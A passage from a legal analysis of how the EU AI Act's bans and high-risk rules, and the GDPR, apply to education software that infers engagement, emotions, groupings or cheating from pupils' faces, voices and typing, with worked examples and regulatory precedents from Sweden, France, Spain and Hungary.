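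A new pupil's embedding is (0.7, 0.3). The software adds up the squared differences from each centre. For group 2, this gives (0.7 - 0.8)² + (0.3 - 0.2)² = 0.02. The results for the other groups are 0.29, 0.52 and 0.29, so the pupil goes into group 2.

The company could argue that group 2 is not a category in the legal sense. In its Guidelines, the European Commission describes categorisation as establishing whether a person's biometric data "belongs to a group with some pre-defined characteristic". Nobody defined a characteristic for group 2 in advance, and it may never become clear what its members have in common.

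This argument is probably wrong for the system described here. The company fixed the four centres before the new pupil arrived, so being closest to (0.8, 0.2) is a characteristic defined in advance, even if nobody can put it into words. The Act requires only "specific categories". The Commission says that categorisation is "typically" based on pre-defined characteristics, which leaves room for other cases. It took this description from a 2012 opinion by European data protection authorities, long before the Act.

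The company has a better case if the software forms new groups in every lesson. No group then exists until the software has analysed the pupils in it, and group 2 on Monday might have nothing to do with group 2 on Tuesday. The company's case is also better if the software assigns each second of video to a group, because a pupil may pass through all four groups in a minute and the software has categorised moments rather than people. But if it adds up the seconds and reports that the pupil is "mostly group 4", it has categorised the pupil.

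Suppose the groups are categories, and one of them closely matches ethnicity. In a year group of 100 pupils, 20 belong to an ethnic minority. Group 4 contains 20 pupils, 18 of them from that minority. Someone who knows only that a pupil is in group 4 would be right 90 per cent of the time in guessing that the pupil belongs to the minority, compared with 20 per cent for a pupil picked at random from the year group.

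This overlap alone probably does not break the ban. The Commission says the ban covers only systems that have inferring a listed trait "as their objective", and a company that has never compared its groups with ethnicity has no such objective. The Commission's draft high-risk guidelines similarly say that a system falls into the high-risk category only if its output is the sensitive trait, and the output "Group 4" does not identify anyone's ethnicity.

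The legal position changes when someone uses the overlap. A company that tries different numbers of groups until one of them isolates the minority is building an ethnicity detector, whatever it calls the result. A school that notices the pattern and uses group 4 to choose pupils for a "cultural integration" course is using the system to infer who belongs to the minority, even if the company didn't know about the overlap. A company that learns of the overlap and does nothing has a weaker case than one that never knew, although the Act doesn't specify when its objective changes. A company can check for the overlap by labelling a test dataset by ethnicity, which the exemption for datasets probably allows.

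Article 5(1)(g) lists race but not ethnic origin, and whether the integration course would break the ban could depend on that difference. In the draft, the European Commission treats airport cameras that sort travellers by inferred ethnic origin as high-risk rather than banned. The Commission does not explain how software could infer ethnic origin from faces without also inferring race, and a school would be unwise to rely on the difference. Even if neither rule applied, treating group 4 worse than the others could amount to unlawful discrimination.

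### The high-risk uses in Annex III

Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk. Six entries could apply to a latent-feature system in education.

| Entry | Listed use | Possible latent-feature system |
|---|---|---|
| 1(b) | Biometric categorisation by sensitive traits | Detects signs of ADHD in eye movements |
| 1(c) | Emotion recognition, where it is not banned | Reports a speaker's arousal to help an autistic student |
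| 3(a) | Admission or assignment to institutions or programmes | Scores applicants' recorded interviews |
| 3(b) | Evaluating learning outcomes | Marks oral exams from voice embeddings |
| 3(c) | Assessing the level of education a person will receive | Places pupils in a beginners' or advanced class |
| 3(d) | Monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests | Watches students through webcams |

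The most detailed explanation of these entries is in the draft high-risk guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026. They are not binding, and the final version may differ. The Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page says the consultation closed on 23 July 2026 and still described the guidelines as a draft. Secure Privacy, a software vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. A limited search in December 2026 found no final version.

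Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. On the Commission's reading, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category by requiring a teacher to confirm every result. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is also not enough if the provider's examples or sales material promote them. The Commission assesses "split architectures" as a whole, so a company cannot avoid the category by dividing a high-risk system into parts that look harmless individually. The passage on split architectures concerns the high-risk rules, but it also supports treating an encoder and its prediction head as one system under the ban on inferring emotions.

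The most important passage in the draft for engagement systems concerns entry 3(b). The Commission distinguishes summative evaluation, which counts towards a grade or qualification, from formative evaluation, which gives feedback while students learn. It considers a system high-risk under this entry only if the system contributes to summative evaluation. It expressly excludes "learning analytics platforms that track student engagement" and give teachers insights.

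The Act could therefore either ban the webcam system or leave it almost unregulated. The school may not use the system if it infers an emotion. But if it measures only attention, and attention is not an emotion, no high-risk duties would apply, even though the system films the same children and gives the teacher the same score.

The Act's wording makes this generous reading of 3(b) doubtful. As Limante quotes it, the entry covers evaluating learning outcomes "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". Adaptive software that tests a pupil and then chooses easier or harder material appears to do that. The Commission leaves it out, but a court might include it. Such a ruling would matter a great deal for software that estimates from a pupil's voice how well they have understood a lesson. It would matter less for the webcam system, because paying attention is not obviously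 a learning outcome.

An engagement system can also become high-risk through the way a school uses it. The Commission gives the example of a learning assistant that mainly provides feedback, which it considers high-risk because teachers also use its reports when they decide on grades. A school that based 20 per cent of the final mark on participation, as measured by engagement scores, would be in a similar position. The company might have sold the system only for feedback, but under Article 25 a deployer that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties, which few schools could meet.

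Two of the draft's examples under entry 1(c) bear on the dispute about attention. One is a car system that monitors drivers' posture, expressions and gaze to detect when they lose focus, which the European Commission says is not emotion recognition. This example gives providers of attention monitors only limited support, because the Commission explains "loses focus" as drowsiness, falling asleep or a sudden health problem, all of which are physical states. The other is a smartwatch that tells its user whether they are sad, curious, happy or bored, which the Commission does classify as emotion recognition. Curiosity is close to interest, so this example makes it a little harder to argue that interest is not an emotion.

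### The filter, and why profiling removes it

Some systems with a listed use are not high-risk because they have little influence on decisions. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system, through what the Commission calls the filter, if it does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of a completed human activity, such as correcting the wording of an exam that a teacher has written.
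- It detects patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher who suddenly marks more strictly, without replacing or influencing the earlier assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as translating the documents in an application.

The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies. It must document the assessment and register the system in an EU database, and an authority can fine it for misclassifying a system to avoid the rules.

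The filter never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling has the same meaning as in the GDPR, which the European Commission explains as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance, interests, reliability or behaviour. Predicting something about people is normally profiling, but sorting them by age or height is not necessarily.

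A latent-feature system predicts something about a person from their face, voice or movement, so it almost always involves profiling. If its use is listed in Annex III, its provider can therefore rarely rely on the exemption from high-risk status. For example, the provider of a system that scores recorded interviews cannot exempt it by calling the score "preparatory", even if an admissions officer reads every application afterwards. But profiling only removes the exemption for listed uses and does not make a system high-risk on its own, so an engagement score with no use listed in Annex III stays outside it, however much profiling is involved.

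### What a system outside both bans would still owe

If neither ban covers a latent-feature system, the duties that apply to it depend on its use and the form of its output. The table follows the Commission's draft and assumes that attention is not an emotion.

| System | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027 | Notice under Article 50(3) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention score from 0 to 100, for feedback only | No | Probably not |
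| "Low", "medium" or "high" attention, for feedback only | No | Probably |
| Unlabelled groups 1 to 4, for feedback only | No | Probably, if the groups are fixed |
| Exam forecast used to place pupils in classes | Yes, under 3(c) | Only if it also sorts pupils into categories |
| ADHD screening from eye movements | Yes, under 1(b) | Yes |

Article 50(3) requires deployers to tell people exposed to an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system that it is operating. The school, rather than the company, must give this information clearly, no later than when a person is first exposed. A general statement on the school's website would probably not be enough for pupils who join a lesson by webcam. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm. The law firm Faegre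 Drinker (2026) notes that the EU's new code of practice on AI-generated content does not cover this duty, so schools must use the Commission's guidelines instead.

The high-risk duties are much heavier. Limante lists risk management, data governance, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity among the requirements for the system. The provider must also run a quality management system, assess the product's conformity before selling it, attach a CE mark and monitor it afterwards. The school must use the system correctly, train its staff and keep logs. Public schools must register their use of the system in the EU database and may have to assess its effect on fundamental rights.

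The data governance and accuracy requirements could be difficult for a latent-feature system to meet. A company that predicts exam results from faces would need to show that its training data are representative of the pupils at the schools that buy the system. If the score depends on the lighting in the room, the system could be accurate on average but make large errors for pupils with dark skin or poor webcams. Meaningful human oversight is also hard when neither the teacher nor the company knows what the embedding's numbers represent.

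Technical standards are supposed to help companies meet these requirements, because authorities presume that a product complies if it follows the standards. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to a note from the European Parliament's research service.

### An exam-monitoring system

A university wants to use software to watch students during online final exams. The software turns images of each student's eyes and head, along with their typing rhythm, into embeddings. A prediction head, trained on earlier exams in which staff had confirmed who cheated, gives each student a score from 0 to 100, and a member of staff reviews everyone who scores above 80. At the start of the exam, the software also compares each student's face with the photograph on their student card.

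The Commission accepts gaze tracking in exams, so whether the ban on inferring emotions applies depends on what else affects the system's score. If the system gives higher scores to students who look nervous than to others with the same gaze and typing, it may be inferring anxiety. The analysis below assumes that tests show no such effect.

The ban on biometric categorisation in Article 5(1)(g) does not apply to sorting people into "flagged" and "not flagged". These may be categories, but neither is a trait listed in that provision.

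None of the biometric entries in Annex III covers the system. Entry 1(a) covers identifying people remotely but excludes verification, such as comparing a student with their own photograph. Entry 1(b) covers categorising people by sensitive traits, and suspicion of cheating is not a sensitive trait. Entry 1(c) covers emotion recognition, and the system infers no emotion or intention.

The European Commission interprets entry 3(d), on exam monitoring, as covering systems that both monitor students and detect prohibited behaviour during a test that leads to a grade. This system meets those conditions, so the entry applies. It would not be high-risk under 3(d) if the university used it only in ungraded practice tests or to check homework for plagiarism.

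The software profiles students because it evaluates their behaviour to estimate who is cheating. The classification stays the same even though, as the company points out, a person makes every decision.

The company could try to redesign the product to match an example in the draft, in which a human invigilator notices a student behaving suspiciously and asks an AI system to confirm or dispel the suspicion. The system compares the student's typing and mouse movements with those of known cheats and writes a report. The European Commission considers the system exempt because it improves the result of a completed human activity.

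This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the draft. An invigilator's suspicion is hardly a completed assessment, and comparing a student with known cheats looks like a clear case of profiling. Elsewhere, the Commission counts it as profiling when software assigns children to schools by home address, siblings and available places. It is difficult to see why analysing someone's typing for signs of dishonesty would not count too. The Commission may drop the example from the final version, so the company should not base a product on it.

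The university may therefore use the system. The high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027, unless the exemption for older systems covers the software. If "flagged" is a category, the university must already tell students about the system under Article 50(3). It has little reason not to tell them, since students who know about the software are less likely to cheat.

The high-risk duties matter here because the software can flag more honest students than cheats. If 1,000 students take the exam and 20 cheat, software that flags 90 per cent of cheats and 5 per cent of honest students will flag 18 cheats and 49 honest students. About 73 per cent of the flagged students have done nothing wrong, so staff who trust the score will usually accuse an innocent person. If the software flags 15 per cent of honest students with a disability instead of 5 per cent, their risk of a false accusation triples.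 The provider would have to look for such differences before selling the system, and the university would have to train its staff not to treat a flag as proof.

If the university leaves the software running in ordinary lectures to see who is following, entry 3(d) no longer applies, because nobody is taking a test. The software would then use the same camera and embeddings to produce an attention score, which is either banned or, under the Commission's draft, not high-risk.

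## What data protection law adds

An AI system that the AI Act allows in schools can still be illegal under the GDPR. Article 2(7) of the Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, so both laws apply whenever a system processes personal data. As the Future of Privacy Forum points out, the Commission's Guidelines give the example of a system that falls outside the Act's bans but is unlawful because nobody has a legal basis for processing the data.

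Even if the webcam company's system does not count as emotion recognition under the AI Act, the school must answer most of the remaining questions, because the GDPR places its main duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data.

### The legal basis, and why consent rarely works

The main legal bases a school could use under Article 6 of the GDPR are consent, a legal obligation and a task in the public interest. Consent looks simplest because the school only has to send parents a form.

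A school in Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, tested facial recognition for taking attendance. Sweden's data protection authority, Datainspektionen, described the test in its decision *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2019). Over three weeks, a camera filmed 22 students as they entered their classroom, and software compared their faces with stored pictures. The municipal board responsible for the school estimated that a roll call took 10 minutes per lesson and that the technology would save 17,280 hours a year. Parents gave explicit consent, students could opt out, and the data stayed on an offline computer in a locked cupboard.

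The authority rejected the consent anyway. Students depend on their school for marks, student finance and their chances of further study or work, so they can't freely refuse when the school monitors them. The authority contrasted attendance checks with school photographs, for which consent may be valid, and an engagement score is much closer to an attendance check.

A French court reached a similar conclusion about facial recognition gates that a regional council planned for two secondary schools in Marseille and Nice. In *La Quadrature du Net et autres* (2020), the Tribunal administratif de Marseille found that a signed form did not sufficiently guarantee free consent, because the schools have authority over their students.

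In the most recent case, the Spanish data protection agency fined the Valencian International University €650,000 in November 2025 for using facial recognition in online exams (MLex, *Spanish University fined €650,000 for data protection violations*, 2025). ANECA (2026), the Spanish agency that assesses universities, explains that the students' consent was invalid because the software was the only permitted way to take the exams online.

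This suggests that consent might be valid if students had a real alternative, but the Swedish students had one and their consent was still invalid. Age and setting may explain part of the difference. An adult who can take the same exam at a test centre is freer to refuse than a teenager whose school is taking the register. The alternative must also be easy to choose. According to APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority, one university that introduced facial recognition for online exams in 2022 offered manual identity checks to students who could justify needing them, which puts some pressure on students not to object.

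With the webcam system, a pupil who opted out would be the one without a score beside their name, and the teacher would notice.

A public school may do better with the public-interest basis, which does not require consent but must be set out in law. The Court of Justice of the European Union said in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), a case about declarations of interests in Lithuania, that such a law must serve a public interest and limit privacy only as far as strictly necessary. Datainspektionen accepted that Swedish schools have a legal basis for recording attendance, but found no explicit legal support for doing so with sensitive data or in another more intrusive way. A school that scores engagement is in an even weaker position, unless national law gives it a comparable duty to record how attentive each pupil is.

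### Whether something less intrusive would do

A school with a legal basis must still show that the processing is necessary and proportionate. Datainspektionen considered the intrusion in Skellefteå serious even though it affected only 22 students for three weeks. It also considered the intrusion disproportionate because schools can take attendance in other ways. It fined the board 200,000 kronor and warned that further use would probably be illegal too.

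The French data protection authority, the CNIL, took the same view of the gates in October 2019, saying that badges would be less intrusive and that the schools could not lawfully use the system, according to AFP's *La Cnil s'oppose à la reconnaissance faciale à l'entrée* (2019). Both school boards had approved the project, and the mayor of Nice accused the CNIL of being stuck in the 20th century. According to a question in the Assemblée nationale, the CNIL objected even though the project included asking students for consent. The politicians suspended the trials, according to *First Ever Decision of a French Court Applying GDPR to Facial Recognition*. In February 2020 the Marseille court annulled the decision to launch them. It found that the region had not shown that badges, with video surveillance if necessary, would not be enough, and that the region had no power to start the trials because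 supervising students is the head teachers' job.

In an online lesson, a question to the class or a two-minute quiz is the equivalent of a badge. A quiz interrupts the lesson and cannot show attention minute by minute, but the school would have to show that the extra information from a webcam tool is worth having. That would be difficult if the tool missed as much low engagement as one of the better classifiers in the German classroom study did.

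Fines for schools vary with national law. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection's *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine* (2019) puts the Skellefteå fine at about €20,000 and the Swedish maximum for public authorities at about €1 million. Belgium exempts public bodies from such fines. Rijo's *Zuid-Kempen school group faces 1,000 euro GDPR fine after EU adviser's view* (2026) reports that an Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, concluded in September 2026 that this exemption does not cover privately run schools with public subsidies. The Court does not have to follow that advice.

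### Budapest Bank

The school cases above all involve facial recognition, which the webcam system does not use. The Hungarian decision against Budapest Bank is a closer precedent because the bank's software analysed voices without using them to identify anyone.

Every night, the bank's software searched the new recordings of customer service calls for keywords and estimated each caller's emotional state. It then ranked callers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and staff chose whom to call back. The bank kept the results for 45 days. According to the EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the bank did not tell callers about this analysis or give them a way to object. The Hungarian authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions and fined it about €650,000. CMS, a law firm, lists this as the highest GDPR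 fine in Hungary.

If the software had produced only a "call priority" score from 0 to 100, the order to stop analysing emotions would have been harder to apply. But the bank would still have left callers uninformed and unable to object, which is a breach whether or not the software labels emotions. A school that hid an engagement system from pupils would be committing much the same breaches.

### What the school must assess and explain

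Before processing data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people, the controller must carry out an impact assessment. The assessment must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people's rights and set out measures against them. If a high risk remains despite those measures, the controller must consult the data protection authority before starting. Cameras that systematically monitor children with new technology will almost always require an assessment. Datainspektionen states that the GDPR has no exception for pilots.

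Budapest Bank and the Skellefteå board both had documents of this kind. In its assessment, the bank acknowledged a high risk but included no effective measures against it. The Swedish board concluded that it needed no special risk assessment because it had consent, legal support and good security. Security protects the images from outsiders, but it did not address the main risk to the students, which came from the school's own use of the system.

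For a latent-feature system, a useful assessment would explain what makes the score rise and fall, and which pupils the system scores least accurately. The school can't find this out alone, so it should ask the company for test results before it signs a contract.

*EU law and emotion data* (Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga, 2023) describes a loophole in the GDPR's rules on informing people. When a controller infers data about someone, it has to state only its purpose and the category of data. An employer that analyses job interviews can tell applicants that it infers "emotion data" without saying that it found them anxious. The loophole is wider for a latent-feature system, because a school could announce an "engagement score" without mentioning that the score falls when a pupil frowns.

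Article 15 of the GDPR gives pupils and parents a right to a copy of the pupil's personal data, which would include any stored scores. They would learn very little from a copy of the embedding. If the school relies on the public-interest basis, pupils may also object to the processing, so the system must be able to exclude individual pupils.

### Decisions without a human

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A contract, a law or explicit consent can justify such a decision, subject to safeguards. The article would rarely apply to the webcam system's score, because a teacher who sees it decides what to do, and calling on a pupil does not affect them significantly. It would be more likely to apply to software that automatically moved pupils with low scores to a less advanced class.

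The exam-monitoring system comes closer to automated decision-making. Staff review its flags, but if they confirm nearly all of them, the software is in effect making the decision. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment on credit scoring, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can be an automated decision when someone else relies heavily on it. A university should therefore be able to show that its reviewers often reject the software's flags, as they should if most flagged students are innocent.

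The Future of Privacy Forum asks which law would prevail if the AI Act banned a practice that fell under an exception in Article 22 of the GDPR. The two probably do not conflict, because an exception in Article 22 lifts only that article's restriction and does not permit what another law bans.

### When Article 9 applies

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest laid down in law. The categories include health, ethnic origin, religion, sexual orientation and biometric data used to identify a person uniquely, but emotions are not among them.

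Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga call this a significant gap and argue that emotion data deserve specific protection because they are closely linked to personhood. People often choose carefully whom they let see their feelings, yet a record that an employee belongs to a union receives more protection than a record that she was afraid. But adding emotions to Article 9 would affect much everyday information, including a teacher's note that a pupil came in upset after a quarrel. Adding only emotions that software infers would avoid most of that problem.

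A latent-feature system can still fall under Article 9 for other reasons.

| What the system does | Does Article 9 apply? |
|---|---|
| Scores engagement from a face and takes the pupil's name from the login | Probably not |
| Uses face recognition to match scores to pupils in a classroom | Yes, as biometric identification |
| Compares a student's face with a student card before an exam | Yes, as biometric identification |
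| Screens eye movements for signs of ADHD | Yes, as health data |
| Puts pupils in unlabelled groups, one of which closely matches ethnicity | Possibly, as data revealing ethnic origin |

A classroom camera causes more legal difficulty than a webcam because the extra step of working out who is who may involve biometric identification. The rules for exam identity checks are also stricter under the GDPR than under the AI Act, whose high-risk entry for remote identification excludes verification. Privacy International's *Spain bans facial recognition for online exams* reports that Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, allows such processing only in exceptional cases where the need clearly outweighs the privacy risks. The outcome can depend on the facts, however, as the AEPD received complaints about another online university, UNIR, in 2021 and 2022 and closed that case in its *Resolución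 de archivo de actuaciones*.

Article 9 can also apply to data from the body. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga classify heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance as health data because the GDPR's recitals include information on a person's "physiological" state in that category. The attention estimator that Fragkiadakis and colleagues built uses heart rate from a smartwatch, but the watch data barely improved its estimates. A school that collected this data would have to comply with Article 9 for almost no benefit, and would find it hard to defend the processing as necessary when it helps so little.

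The last row of the table depends on how far Article 9 covers traits that someone could deduce. In the Lithuanian case, the law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission had to publish much of this online, including the names of spouses and partners. Readers could often deduce a person's sexual orientation from the name of their spouse or partner. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that publishing such information counts as processing special category data. It interpreted Article 9 as covering data that reveal a protected trait indirectly, through comparison or deduction, and rejected a narrower reading for data "concerning" health or sexual orientation.

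This ruling qualifies the claim by Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga that emotion data are never a special category. If low mood scores over a school term reveal that a pupil is probably depressed, the scores are also health data, which are a special category.

Applying the Court's reasoning to every face embedding would probably go too far, even though a trained classifier might extract ethnicity or signs of illness from one. A classifier might extract the same traits from a photograph, yet under Recital 51 of the GDPR, processing photographs is not automatically processing of special categories. Extracting a trait from an embedding also takes labelled faces and a trained classifier, whereas anyone can draw a conclusion from a partner's name.

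The case for applying Article 9 is stronger for the unlabelled groups. In the earlier example, 90 per cent of the pupils in group 4 belonged to an ethnic minority. Unlike the AI Act's ban on biometric categorisation, Article 9 does not depend on the system's objective, so the company and the school could be processing data on ethnic origin without intending to. The Court did not say how reliable a deduction must be. Ninety per cent seems high enough to worry about, while a group with slightly more minority pupils than average would reveal very little about any of them.

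### Is an unnamed score accurate?

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. Kupiec argues that inferred emotions can hardly meet this requirement, even when the AI Act allows a system under its medical or safety exception. Software can record a smile, but nobody can check a claim about boredom or contempt against a "ground truth", because feelings can't be observed directly. He adds that an unfair punishment based on a misread face can do as much damage as a factual error in a pupil's file.

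The evidence on performance supports his concern. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga cite a test of eight commercial face-reading programs, which recognised 48 to 62 per cent of expressions correctly and did worse with spontaneous expressions than with posed ones.

But the argument from unverifiability may also rule out statements that data protection law does not forbid, such as a psychologist's record that a patient is anxious or a teacher's note that a pupil seems unhappy. Nobody can verify these directly either. They are acceptable partly because readers know that they are opinions, and because the author can explain them and ask the person concerned. When software displays "bored" as if it were a measurement, readers are not told that it is an opinion, and there is no author who can explain it or ask the pupil.

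One advantage of leaving a score unnamed is that the company claims less. If it says that a score of 65 predicts the rating a trained observer would give, anyone can test that by asking observers. A forecast of an exam result is even easier to check, because the exam eventually takes place. The number of an unlabelled group can hardly be false, because it indicates only that the pupil's embedding is similar to others in the group.

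That advantage shrinks once the school uses the score. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga explain that how accurate data must be depends on why they are processed, citing a Court of Justice case about an exam script. A school buys the webcam system to find out whether a pupil is following the lesson, and for that purpose a score that perfectly predicts how strangers would rate the pupil's face could still be wrong.

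A pupil will find it harder to challenge an unlabelled score than a named emotion. If the software labels a pupil bored, they can say they were concentrating and use their GDPR right to have inaccurate data corrected. A pupil given a score of 65 would have to argue for a different number without knowing what the score measures. If the company says the score has no particular meaning, it avoids the charge of inaccuracy but could be accused of breaching the GDPR's requirement that data be relevant to their purpose, since a school can't easily explain why it needs a number about a child that nobody can interpret.
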